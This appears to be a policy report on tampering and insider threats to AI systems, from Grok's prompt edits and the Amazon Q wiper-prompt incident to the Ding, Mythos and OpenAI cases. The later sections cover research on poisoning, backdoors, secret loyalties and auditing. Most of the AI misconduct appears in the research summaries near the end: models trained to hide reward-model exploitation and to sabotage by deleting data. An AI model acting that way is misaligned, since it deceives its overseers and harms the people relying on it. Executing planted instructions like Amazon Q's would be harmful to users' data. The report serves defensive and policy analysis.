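xAI began publishing the prompts immediately, but the published record soon proved incomplete. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed several lines in the system prompt, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The software developer Simon Willison looked for that line in the history of the published prompts and could not find it. He concluded that xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand and recommended that it publish each one automatically when it went live.

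The company did publish the corrections it made later that month. In November, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited xAI with regularly releasing the full text of its prompts. The institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, examined eight developers, and only one other, Anthropic, did anything comparable.

xAI then seems to have stopped updating the published prompts. According to a September 2026 copy of its GitHub project list, the company, now called SpaceXAI, last updated the Grok prompts on 18 November 2025. It updated several other projects there in the summer of 2026, so it was still using the site. It seems unlikely that the prompts Grok was using stayed the same for those ten months, because the chatbot was under active development. Willison wrote in 2026 that Anthropic was the only major AI company publishing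 the system prompts of its chat products. xAI did release the prompt for its separate coding agent that July, along with the rest of the agent's code.

xAI has published nothing that would let outsiders confirm that it kept its other two promises, which were to have a second person review each change and to set up a monitoring team. If the review was running by July 2025, it did not keep out the prompt lines that xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts. In July 2026, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lowered xAI's overall grade from D to F, and gave it an F for governance and accountability and a D for information sharing. These grades cover far more than prompts, so they are only indirect evidence of whether xAI kept its May 2025 promises.

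No regulator or prosecutor is publicly known to have acted over the May change itself. The closest case is a French criminal investigation that Paris prosecutors opened in January 2025, four months before the change, after complaints that X's algorithms were biased, according to Reuters' *Why French prosecutors are investigating Elon Musk’s X* (2026). They later extended it to Grok, over posts that allegedly denied the Holocaust and over sexualised fake images of real people. Police searched X's Paris office in February 2026, and Musk did not appear for questioning in April. In May 2026 the prosecutor put investigating judges in charge and asked them to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and several companies, including xAI, under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Musk has denied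 the initial accusations and called the investigation politically motivated.

One of the suspected offences is falsifying the operation of an automated data-processing system as part of an organised group. The original complaints concerned X's algorithms, and neither account connects this offence to the prompt change. But its wording concerns what someone did to a system, not only whether they had permission to enter it. If French courts read it broadly, the offence might reach an employee who corrupts a product they are allowed to work on. It is uncertain whether US hacking law covers that case.

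### Amazon Q, July 2025

Amazon Q Developer is an assistant that programmers can add to Visual Studio Code, a popular program for writing software. It can suggest code and run commands on the user's computer. On 13 July 2025 an outsider submitted a change to the assistant's public code, and on 17 July Amazon released version 1.84.0, which contained the outsider's instructions. The instructions were to wipe the user's computer and delete whatever the user kept in Amazon's cloud, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025).

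Amazon's review failed to stop the instructions before they reached users, though accounts differ on how. According to *Amazon’s AI Coding Revealed a Dirty Little Secret* (2025), an opinion column in Advisor Perspectives, Amazon approved the submission without spotting the malicious commands. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says a mistake in its own access settings let the outsider add the code, which the release then included automatically.

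People had installed the assistant more than 964,000 times by then, but that figure covers every version since its launch. AWS has not said how many installations received version 1.84.0, which was available for about a week, so the number of people exposed is unknown.

Amazon learned of the problem from security researchers, who alerted the company on 23 July, according to Toulas (2025) in *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands*. The news site 404 Media published the first account of the breach that morning, and AWS issued a public notice that evening. The Information criticised AWS for not warning customers sooner, because an earlier notice would have let them check their computers at once. A former AWS manager told the publication that the silence was arguably a worse mistake than the malicious code.

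AWS changed its account over the next two days. Its first notice, *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), described an "attempted" unapproved change and said it had not affected any users. In the revised version of 25 July, AWS acknowledged that it had distributed the malicious code to customers, but said that a syntax error in the code had stopped it from working and that no customer's systems had changed.

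Some users disputed this and reported that the code had run, though without doing damage. According to the public vulnerability record, reproduced in ReleaseAlert's *CVE-2025-8217*, the planted code did start when a user opened the program, but the error prevented it from passing its instructions to the assistant. Nobody is known to have lost any data.

The hacker claimed to have broken the code on purpose, which is hard to test because a deliberate syntax error looks the same as an accidental one. According to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the hacker said they could have done much more damage and wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater" and see whether the company would admit the problem.

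No arrest or charge has become public, and AWS's notice refers only to a "threat actor". A prosecutor would have a reasonable case if investigators could identify the person. Robert Tappan Morris also wanted to expose weak security, and he was still convicted for his worm. The same reasoning could apply to someone who used access to Amazon's code that they knew was unauthorized. Attempted damage would be harder to prove, because a person who deliberately wrote instructions that could not run was not trying to delete anything.

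### Why anyone noticed

Users noticed the Grok change within hours because it was clumsy. Golbeck thought someone had programmed in the answer and mistakenly made it come up much more often than intended. If Grok had brought up the killing of farmers only when people asked about South Africa, many users would probably have taken the answer for its ordinary opinion. The instructions planted in Amazon Q were also obviously malicious to anyone who read them, and if they had worked, victims would have noticed their files were gone.

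The February change to Grok was harder to notice because it left certain sources out of answers. People found it because xAI let users read the system prompt. Publishing instructions can therefore expose a change that few people would notice from the product's behaviour, but only if somebody reads them. Amazon's code was also public, yet ten days passed between the hacker's submission and the researchers' warning.

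A subtle change can be hard to detect even for someone who suspects it. Suppose a shopping assistant recommends a certain brand in half of its answers, and a tamperer wants it to do so more often. The invented figures below assume that a tester compares answers from before and after the change, accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, and wants an 80 per cent chance of catching a real change.

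| Share of answers recommending the brand | Answers needed from each version |
|---|---|
| Rises from 50% to 90% | about 17 |
| Rises from 50% to 60% | about 390 |
| Rises from 50% to 52% | about 9,800 |

The number of answers needed to detect a change grows roughly with the inverse square of its size, so an effect one-fifth as large takes about 25 times as many. The tester also has to know which question to ask. Someone who changes the answers for only a few users, or on only one rare topic, could avoid this kind of test altogether. The two cases from 2025 therefore don't show how often people make subtle changes to deployed products, because such changes would be missing from the public record.

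Catching a malicious change quickly would matter more with a more capable system. An AGI with access to people's computers similar to Amazon Q's might do irreversible damage in far less than a week. Amazon's customers escaped harm because the planted code contained an error, not because anyone caught the change in time, and a competent attacker would test the instructions first.

### When the company is the only witness

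Everything publicly known about who changed Grok's prompt in May comes from xAI, and many people doubted its explanation at the time. Before xAI gave its account, the investor Paul Graham wrote that the behaviour looked like a bug in a recent update. He hoped it was not, because it would be very bad if the people who controlled widely used AIs "editorialized on the fly". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI and a competitor of Musk's, sarcastically predicted a "full and transparent explanation". The Decoder suspected that xAI was steering Grok towards Musk's politics.

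Their suspicion had some basis. Musk has often claimed that South African politicians promote the killing of white people, and he was posting about it that week, after the US admitted a group of white South Africans as refugees. But these statements are equally consistent with an order from an executive and with the independent act of an employee who shared Musk's opinion or wanted to please him. No public evidence shows that Musk or any other executive asked for the change.

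The public also has no evidence that would rule out an executive's order. xAI did not release a record of who edited the prompt or explain how that person got around the review. A company in this position has an obvious reason to blame a single employee, since the alternative is to blame its management. The explanation may be true, but a company hiding an executive's order could have published the same statement.

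Amazon had much less control than xAI over what the public learned. The hacker spoke to journalists, researchers could examine the released code, and users could report what happened on their own machines. AWS's first notice made the incident sound like a failed attempt, but anyone with a copy of version 1.84.0 could check whether that was true. Outsiders could collect Grok's strange replies, but the evidence about who was responsible was on xAI's own systems.

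Police can obtain such evidence with a search warrant, as they did in Paris, though they need to suspect a crime first. Laws that require developers to report serious incidents provide another way to obtain it, but the company would write the report itself. To check the report, an authority would need access to the underlying records and some assurance that nobody had altered them.

### Controls on prompts and releases

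The most direct control is review by a second person. xAI had such a process, and somebody got around it. A written rule requiring approval is easy to ignore, so the software that deploys new prompts should block each change until someone other than its author approves it. The reviewer also has to read the change carefully. Two saboteurs working together could still approve each other's changes, but needing an accomplice increases the risk of exposure.

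Signed releases protect users against a different kind of tampering, in which someone alters the software on its way to them. The developer signs each version with a secret key, and the user's computer checks the signature before installing the software. If the file has been altered, the check fails. Signing would not have protected Amazon's customers, because Amazon itself released version 1.84.0. A signature would give users more assurance if the signing system accepted only code that a second person had reviewed.

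Public prompts allow outsiders to look for changes that the company missed or made itself. But readers have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use, and in July 2025 Grok's was not. A published prompt may also be only part of what shapes an answer. Willison found that Anthropic's published prompts left out the descriptions of the tools its model could use. The Decoder reported that after xAI reversed the February change, Grok's answers about Musk and misinformation remained milder than before, although the prompt was supposedly back to normal. It suspected that xAI was also influencing Grok by other means, such as further training. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for openness about those as well.

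Tamper-evident logs are the most useful control for finding out afterwards who did what. Every time someone changes the prompt, the system adds an entry with the new text, the time and the accounts that wrote and approved it. It also computes a hash from that entry and the hash before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Here eₙ is the new entry, H is the hash function, and hₙ is the resulting hash. If someone later rewrites entry 40, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. The company could hide the change by recalculating those hashes, unless an outsider, such as an auditor, already held a copy of a recent hash. Such a log would have shown which account changed Grok's prompt, but not whether someone had told the account's owner to do it.

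A chief executive could get around most of these controls. They could order two employees to write and approve a change, and the signing system would accept it. They could also stop publishing prompts, or publish an incomplete version, without breaking any promise that a court would obviously enforce. The log is harder to defeat if an outsider holds the hashes, because the executive cannot quietly rewrite an old entry. But they could still have someone make the change through a system that keeps no log, or refuse to let anyone see the entries. An auditor with a legal right to inspect the records and the running system would make both riskier, and employees who can safely report a suspicious order would also help.

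Some protection can run on the user's machine, outside the developer's control. After the Amazon incident, Itay Ravia of Aim Security told SC Media that programmers need safeguards on their own machines that detect malicious instructions even when an assistant has been compromised. A simpler version is a separate program that asks the user before an agent deletes anything. This would work whether an outsider, a rogue employee or an executive had altered the agent, provided that the agent could not switch the program off. It would not stop a chatbot like Grok from misleading people, since that does not require deleting files.

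## People with authorised access: Linwei Ding, the Mythos Preview contractor and the OpenAI recording device

A company cannot lock its engineers out of the systems they work on. Three recent cases, at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, each involved someone the company had given access. A jury convicted the Google engineer of stealing trade secrets. The OpenAI engineer has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and no charges are publicly known in the Anthropic case.

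### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google restricted its most sensitive documents to employees whose work required them, including Ding. Between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account.

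The files described Google's custom AI chips, the systems that join thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and the software that manages them. They concerned the hardware and software used to train and run models, not model weights.

Google's monitoring might have caught Ding. It recorded certain file transfers and compared where employees logged in with where they scanned their badges. Prosecutors say he copied the material in a way that helped him avoid immediate detection. Less than a month after his first upload, the head of a Chinese start-up called Rongshu was emailing him about a job as its chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai. He did not tell Google about Rongshu or Zhisuan.

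Google first noticed a later upload, which Ding made from China on 2 December 2023, copying more files to a second personal account. By 8 December a Google investigator was questioning him about it. Ding said he wanted evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He kept his network access for another three weeks.

Around 29 December, Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It then searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when he was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

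On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* says he stole more than 2,000 pages and told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. His lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026).

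### What the Economic Espionage Act requires

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 contains two main offences, and the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of each. Theft of trade secrets carries up to 10 years per count. The thief must intend to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and must intend or know that the theft will injure the owner. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years per count and requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or an organisation it controls.

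Before the trial, Ding argued that the espionage charge could not apply because no government had sponsored the theft. But Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the statute does not require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News reported.

But prosecutors still had to prove what Ding intended or knew, and on 20 August 2026 Chhabria overturned the seven espionage convictions because they had not done so. In the order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. Some of the prosecution's evidence, such as a presentation that cited Chinese AI policy and an application to a state-sponsored talent programme, dated from November and December 2023, after the charged thefts had ended that spring.

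Timing could also matter in other cases. An insider who copies files before considering giving them to a foreign government may escape the more serious charge for the copying, although handing them over would be a new offence.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the standard range was zero to six months, and the judge exceeded it because he thought it understated the seriousness of the theft. Ding must also pay about $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine of $25,000 according to NDTV Profit, or $2,500 according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

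Both sides are appealing. The Justice Department wants the espionage convictions reinstated, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is contesting his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Ding's company, Zhisuan, along with the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, but the indictment alleges that Ding signed 7 per cent of Zhisuan over to a MiraclePlus affiliate in return for capital.

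The act might also cover tampering with a model, because it prohibits altering or destroying a trade secret without authorisation, and weights that a company keeps secret would probably qualify. An engineer who secretly retrained a model to serve a foreign government could then be guilty of economic espionage without taking any files. If the engineer acted out of ideology or spite, the ordinary trade secret offence would be hard to apply, because it requires an intent to benefit someone economically. This helps explain why Banerjee and Aarne consider the law less certain where no foreign government is involved. The Ding ruling shows that even a real foreign connection may not be enough for a conviction if prosecutors cannot prove what the insider was thinking at the time.

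Hacking law works poorly against insiders such as Ding, who was entitled to open the files he took. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone entitled to obtain information from a computer does not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by obtaining it for a forbidden purpose.

### The Mythos Preview contractor

Anthropic thought its Claude Mythos Preview model could enable dangerous cyber attacks, so in April 2026 it offered the model only to selected partners, including Apple, Amazon and Cisco. A small private group on the chat platform Discord gained access to the model on the day of the announcement. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, says that the group used the credentials of a member who was an Anthropic contractor and information that had leaked from Mercor, an AI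 start-up.

Much of this account depends on Bloomberg's reporting and its source. Bloomberg reported that the group avoided cyber attacks and used the model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Its source said the group had access to several other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating, and said it had no indication that the access extended beyond the contractor's environment or that anyone had compromised Anthropic's own systems. In the statement as The Decoder reports it, Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied what the group did with the model.

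As far as is publicly known, Anthropic has not announced the result of its investigation. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which it published in September, covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of the misuse cases in it involved a model of the Mythos class or the related Fable class, and that case was illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers without permission. This is consistent with the story that the Discord group did nothing harmful, but it is weak evidence because Anthropic chose the most notable cases, and a group building test websites would be unlikely to be included.

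A prosecutor could probably charge the people who used somebody else's credentials, since unauthorised access can be a crime even when the intruder does no damage. The contractor's legal position would depend on what the contract allowed and whether the contractor meant to let the others in.

### Using a model and holding its weights

The Discord group could use Mythos Preview, but no public evidence shows that they had a copy of it. A hosted model stays on the provider's machines, and users send it text and get text back. The provider can record the exchange and close the account, as Anthropic did with the GTG-1002 hackers. Users cannot retrain the model to stop refusing requests, and nothing they type changes the answers other customers get unless the provider later trains on their conversations.

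Someone who copies a model's weights can retrain the model in private and pass it on, and the developer cannot disable the stolen copy. To run a large model at a useful speed, they would still need many specialised chips and software to coordinate them. The documents Ding stole covered roughly that hardware and software, so they would be more valuable to someone who also had a model's weights.

Distillation gives an actor something in between, an imitation that they control completely but that may be less capable than the original.

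Stolen weights are therefore much more useful than a stolen password to a malicious actor who wants to release a harmful AI. But neither would let the actor secretly change the version other people rely on.

### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI employees found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. OpenAI dismissed him.

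The criminal complaint says that Alfozan used an internal tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and the locations of executive meetings. Cameras recorded him near the room about six times in September, although he was not authorised to enter it, according to Associated Press' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. After finding the recorder, OpenAI installed a camera in the room, which filmed him on 5 October going in and looking behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found a second, similar device. OpenAI says its AI models helped it work out where the first recorder came from and who planted it.

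No court has decided whether these allegations are true. Alfozan faces one charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries a maximum of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. The complaint gives no motive. In a later filing, quoted in The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, prosecutors suggested he might have wanted to improve his business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. They said he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. They also alleged he had bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October.

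Alfozan's lawyers replied that he was about to have an interview for US citizenship. According to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, the Saudi consulate offered to pay his bail and promised not to give him travel documents. Judge Alex Tse still held him without bail on 19 October. Tse later released him on a $1 million bond, as The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) reported in late November. The trial is expected in January.

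OpenAI said at the time of the arrest that it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. A company might not know so early in an investigation whether someone had done so, but nothing public contradicts OpenAI's statement.

None of the three cases includes a confirmed theft of weights. In other cases, people with permission to hold weights have leaked them. In January 2024 Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of one of Mistral's older models. A state that stole a model would have no reason to put it online, so the developer might never find out.

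### How long each act went unnoticed

| Act | Access the person had | Time until discovery | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding's uploads, May 2022 to May 2023 | Permission to read the files | 19 months from the first, 8 from the last | Google learned of his start-up and searched his history |
| Ding's upload of 2 December 2023 | The same | 6 days at most | Google detected the upload |
| Use of Mythos Preview | A contractor's credentials | Not public | Not public; Bloomberg reported it |
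| Recorder at OpenAI (alleged) | Entry to the building but not the room | About 2 days | Employees found the device |

Logs are only useful if something prompts a person to read them. Google had the evidence against Ding for more than a year and a half before anyone searched his network history and found the uploads. If the investigator who questioned him on 8 December had run the same search, Google would have known three weeks sooner and Ding would have had less time with its systems.

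Early discovery also helps less with theft than with tampering, because a developer may be able to restore an altered model but cannot take back copied weights. If the weights were those of an AGI, discovering the theft after two days might be little better than discovering it after 19 months, so protection has to come mainly from preventing the theft.

None of the three cases involved changing a model, and someone who did change one might not leave the signs that gave people away here. Ding moved files out of Google's network and started a company with what he learned. Alfozan allegedly left an object in a room. An employee who corrupts training data may not need to take anything out, meet investors or enter a room where they don't belong, so monitoring for data leaving the company would have little to detect.

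### What the cases say about deterrence

Severe penalties were in force before any of this happened, and each of Ding's thefts was punishable by 10 years in prison. He had also signed an employment agreement and a code of conduct that required him to keep Google's secrets, and Google trained its staff to protect them. Ding stole the secrets anyway, and at sentencing Chhabria said that he "knew very well what he was doing", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

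The sentences judges impose are much shorter than the maximum. In the same federal district, Anthony Levandowski got 18 months for taking secrets from Google's self-driving car project, which his judge called the biggest trade secret crime he had ever seen, according to the US Department of Justice. President Trump pardoned him before he served any of it. Peter Kim, an engineer who took secrets from the chip company Broadcom and used them at a Chinese start-up, got eight months, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*.

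Someone in Ding's position who had studied these cases would have weighed a senior job with shares in the company against perhaps a year in prison if caught. In Becker's terms, both the probability of being caught and the actual penalty were low.

US sentencing guidelines for theft depend heavily on the victim's financial loss. Ding's range may have been so low partly because Google still had its documents. Financial loss would be a strange way to measure the theft of model weights. If someone copied a dangerous model, the main harm might fall on people who had never dealt with the developer, and the developer's loss could be small or hard to prove.

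Leaving the country can reduce the chance of punishment to almost nothing. The Straits Times describes two former Twitter employees accused of helping Saudi officials identify critics of the kingdom. A jury convicted one, Ahmad Abouammo, in 2022, but the other, Ali Alzabarah, left the US before prosecutors could charge him. Ding and Alfozan both had one-way tickets. The FBI searched Ding's home one day before his flight and arrested Alfozan three days before his. If either company had called the police a week later, its suspect might have left before he could be tried.

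A few criminal cases can't show how well the law deters people, because the people it deterred don't appear in them. Nor do the insiders who were never caught, and they were probably more careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careless and careful thieves are equally common, but a company catches 80 per cent of the careless ones and 10 per cent of the careful ones. Eight out of nine thieves it catches will then be careless, although only half of all thieves are.

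Prosecutors also choose which cases to bring and which to drop. In April 2025 Chhabria said he could not "shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have charged Ding if a different country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. In July 2026 the Justice Department ended a 15-year-old economic espionage prosecution of Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, and it cannot bring the charges again, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026). The public record is therefore a poor guide to who steals from AI companies, or how often.

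### Vetting and monitoring staff

Companies can check people before hiring them and keep checking afterwards. Checks before hiring would have done little in Ding's case, because he had worked at Google for three years before his first upload, and the Chinese job and start-up came later. Regular questions about outside work, checked against public information, would have been more likely to expose him, because by April 2023 Rongshu was telling investors that he was its chief technology officer. Contractors need the same checks as employees, since in the Mythos case one person's credentials let in a whole group.

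Any such check will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, of whom five would misuse their access, and its check catches four of the five but also flags one in twenty of the others. It will flag about 254 people, and 250 of them will have done nothing wrong. A flag may justify a closer look at someone's access logs, but it is a poor reason to dismiss the person.

Closer scrutiny intrudes on people's privacy. The evidence against Alfozan includes prompts from a chatbot account associated with his wife and material from his phone. Police may have good reason to search these when they suspect a crime. But an employer that routinely watched its employees' private accounts would learn about their illnesses, debts and families, and usually nothing about security. Companies can get much of the benefit by recording what people do at work with weights, training data and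 prompts, and leaving private accounts and devices to police with a warrant.

Ding and Alfozan are both foreign citizens, but two cases are too few to show that foreign staff pose a greater risk, and Chhabria's remark suggests that nationality or the country involved may affect which cases reach court. Both men were also lawful permanent residents, so the US government had already vetted them. A ban on foreign staff would deprive AI companies of many of their researchers, and it would not stop a chief executive or an American employee with a grievance.

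Supporters of stricter checks can point out that some governments put pressure on their citizens abroad. According to prosecutors, the Saudi royal told Alfozan that his country needed him more than the US did. Such pressure is a reason to ask everyone with sensitive access about foreign contacts and job offers, and to help employees who report it, but it does not justify treating someone's nationality as evidence against them. Courts can correct some unfairness in individual cases, though they do not always find any. Law360 reported in June 2026 that Chhabria had rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, and had let the theft convictions stand.

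The hardest objection to monitoring employees is that it will detect a whistleblower copying evidence of wrongdoing for a regulator as well as an employee copying secrets for a rival. The AZB's *FBI Arrests Former OpenAI Engineer Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* reports that OpenAI recently dismissed three researchers after an internal investigation into how they had handled sensitive information. The researchers dispute the company's account and worry that employees will be less willing to discuss AI safety. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, because the company has the records.

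An employee may be the only person who could expose an executive's secret order to change a model. A legislature could protect employees who take evidence to a named authority and still punish those who sell it. The company could also have its monitoring team report to someone other than the chief executive, so that a chief executive who gave the order isn't alerted when an employee starts saving evidence.

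## Objectives hidden during training: what experiments have shown

When an employee corrupts a model's training, the evidence is in the model and in the company's records of how it was built. A law against planting hidden objectives works only if someone can find them there. Researchers have tested how hard this is by planting objectives in models and then trying to remove or detect them.

### From sabotage to secret loyalty

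Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on a model's integrity into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes a model worse, for example less intelligent or more expensive to run, while subversion makes it advance the attacker's interests. A sabotaged coding assistant writes poor code for everyone, but a subverted one might write good code for most customers and insecure code for a particular government.

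Developers can detect sabotage fairly easily because they routinely measure what their models can do. Banerjee and Aarne think attackers are unlikely to invest much in sabotage today, but expect this to change if AI becomes central to weapons development. States have sabotaged weapons programmes before, most famously with Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged equipment in Iran's nuclear programme.

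The crudest form of subversion is a systematic bias, such as a slant towards the Chinese Communist Party in every political answer. Testers can find it by repeatedly asking the model about sensitive topics. But people disagree about what a neutral answer would be, so a court would struggle to apply a law against biased models.

A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until the attacker's condition occurs. In one of Banerjee and Aarne's examples, a military drone passes its tests but fails to engage the attacker's forces on the battlefield.

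A model with a secret loyalty would work out for itself how to serve a particular person or organisation, without needing a fixed cue, and could change its methods to avoid detection. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the most serious long-term threat. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a limited loyalty that appeared only in certain circumstances. They found that behavioural tests mostly failed to detect it, but checking the training data could identify poisoned examples.

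### How few documents it takes

Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge amount of text, much of it from the public web, then post-train it on smaller and more carefully chosen data to make it helpful and safe. Anyone can put text on the web, so pretraining is the stage outsiders can most easily influence.

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the pretraining text, which becomes impractical as datasets grow. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by pretraining 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up the weights. The largest trained on 260 billion tokens, or word fragments. Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

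The poison taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. To measure this, the researchers used perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ))

Here N is the number of tokens and p(xᵢ) is the probability that a language model assigns to token i given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 50 means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the phrase raised perplexity by more than 50.

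With 250 documents, the phrase raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, but with 100 documents the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's usual training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's. The number of documents therefore mattered much more than their share of the text. Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning becomes easier as models grow, because an attacker can hide the same number of documents in more text.

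The planted behaviour was simple and did little harm, since a user would immediately notice the gibberish. The researchers chose it because they could measure it without post-training the models. They did not test whether it would survive post-training, and in a related experiment further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. They also put the documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters.

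The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned post-training data to make models answer harmful requests the models would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples mattered most to whether the attack worked, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Companies often buy post-training data from contractors, and an attacker might get a job with one. A law that protects only the developer's own offices and staff would not cover those contractors.

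In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since planted a harmful behaviour that survived clean post-training, and tests of the models' abilities showed no sign of it. However, they used far more poisoned data than 250 documents.

All these researchers controlled the training themselves. The best-known claim that an outsider poisoned a company's model concerns DeepSeek R1. Banerjee and Aarne present the case as established, but they cite only an article co-written by the security researcher who claims responsibility, known as Pliny the Liberator. Getting a model to drop its safeguards doesn't prove that planted text was the cause, because people also jailbreak models that nobody has poisoned. The case is best treated as the researcher's own claim unless an investigator can prove it using DeepSeek's training records, or by comparison with a second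 model trained without the text.

### Safety training may leave a backdoor in place

Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in models, as an attacker might, and reported in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that the backdoors survived the safety training of the time. Lamerton and Roger summarise the results as showing that adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train against it, could hide a backdoor instead of removing it.

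Models and training methods have changed greatly since then, so the experiment can't show how well today's safety training would work. But safety training still corrects only behaviour that the developer sees, and if the attacker's condition never occurs during training, the developer sees nothing to correct. A statute that merely required safety training would therefore give little protection against backdoors.

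### Teams and agents that hunt for planted objectives

In 2025 Marks and colleagues had four human teams investigate a model without telling them what its hidden objective was. Developers often train a model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. According to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), the model under investigation had learned to exploit systematic biases in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

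The result shows that people can find an objective that a model has learned to conceal, but the teams had good reason to expect one. Someone auditing a company's new model would not know whether there was anything to find, and would also have to avoid accusing an innocent developer.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment at Anthropic that included benign models. The team trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and added two benign versions. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with the models. A researcher then had two hours to review the results and decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, which tossing a coin for each model would achieve one time in 32. He was more than 97 per cent confident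 in identifying each saboteur, and gave each benign model a less than 50 per cent chance of being one.

Working alone, the agent would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. It nearly always flagged the sabotage in its summaries of individual conversations, but it lost this evidence when it combined thousands of conversations into an overall report. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the worst scores. Under a law that accepted a purely automated audit, the other two saboteurs would have passed.

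The test was also easier than a real one might be. Nobody had trained the saboteur models to hide their sabotage, and the goal of sabotaging Anthropic appeared explicitly in one model's reasoning. The researcher has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, so an outsider who knew the company less well might have done worse.

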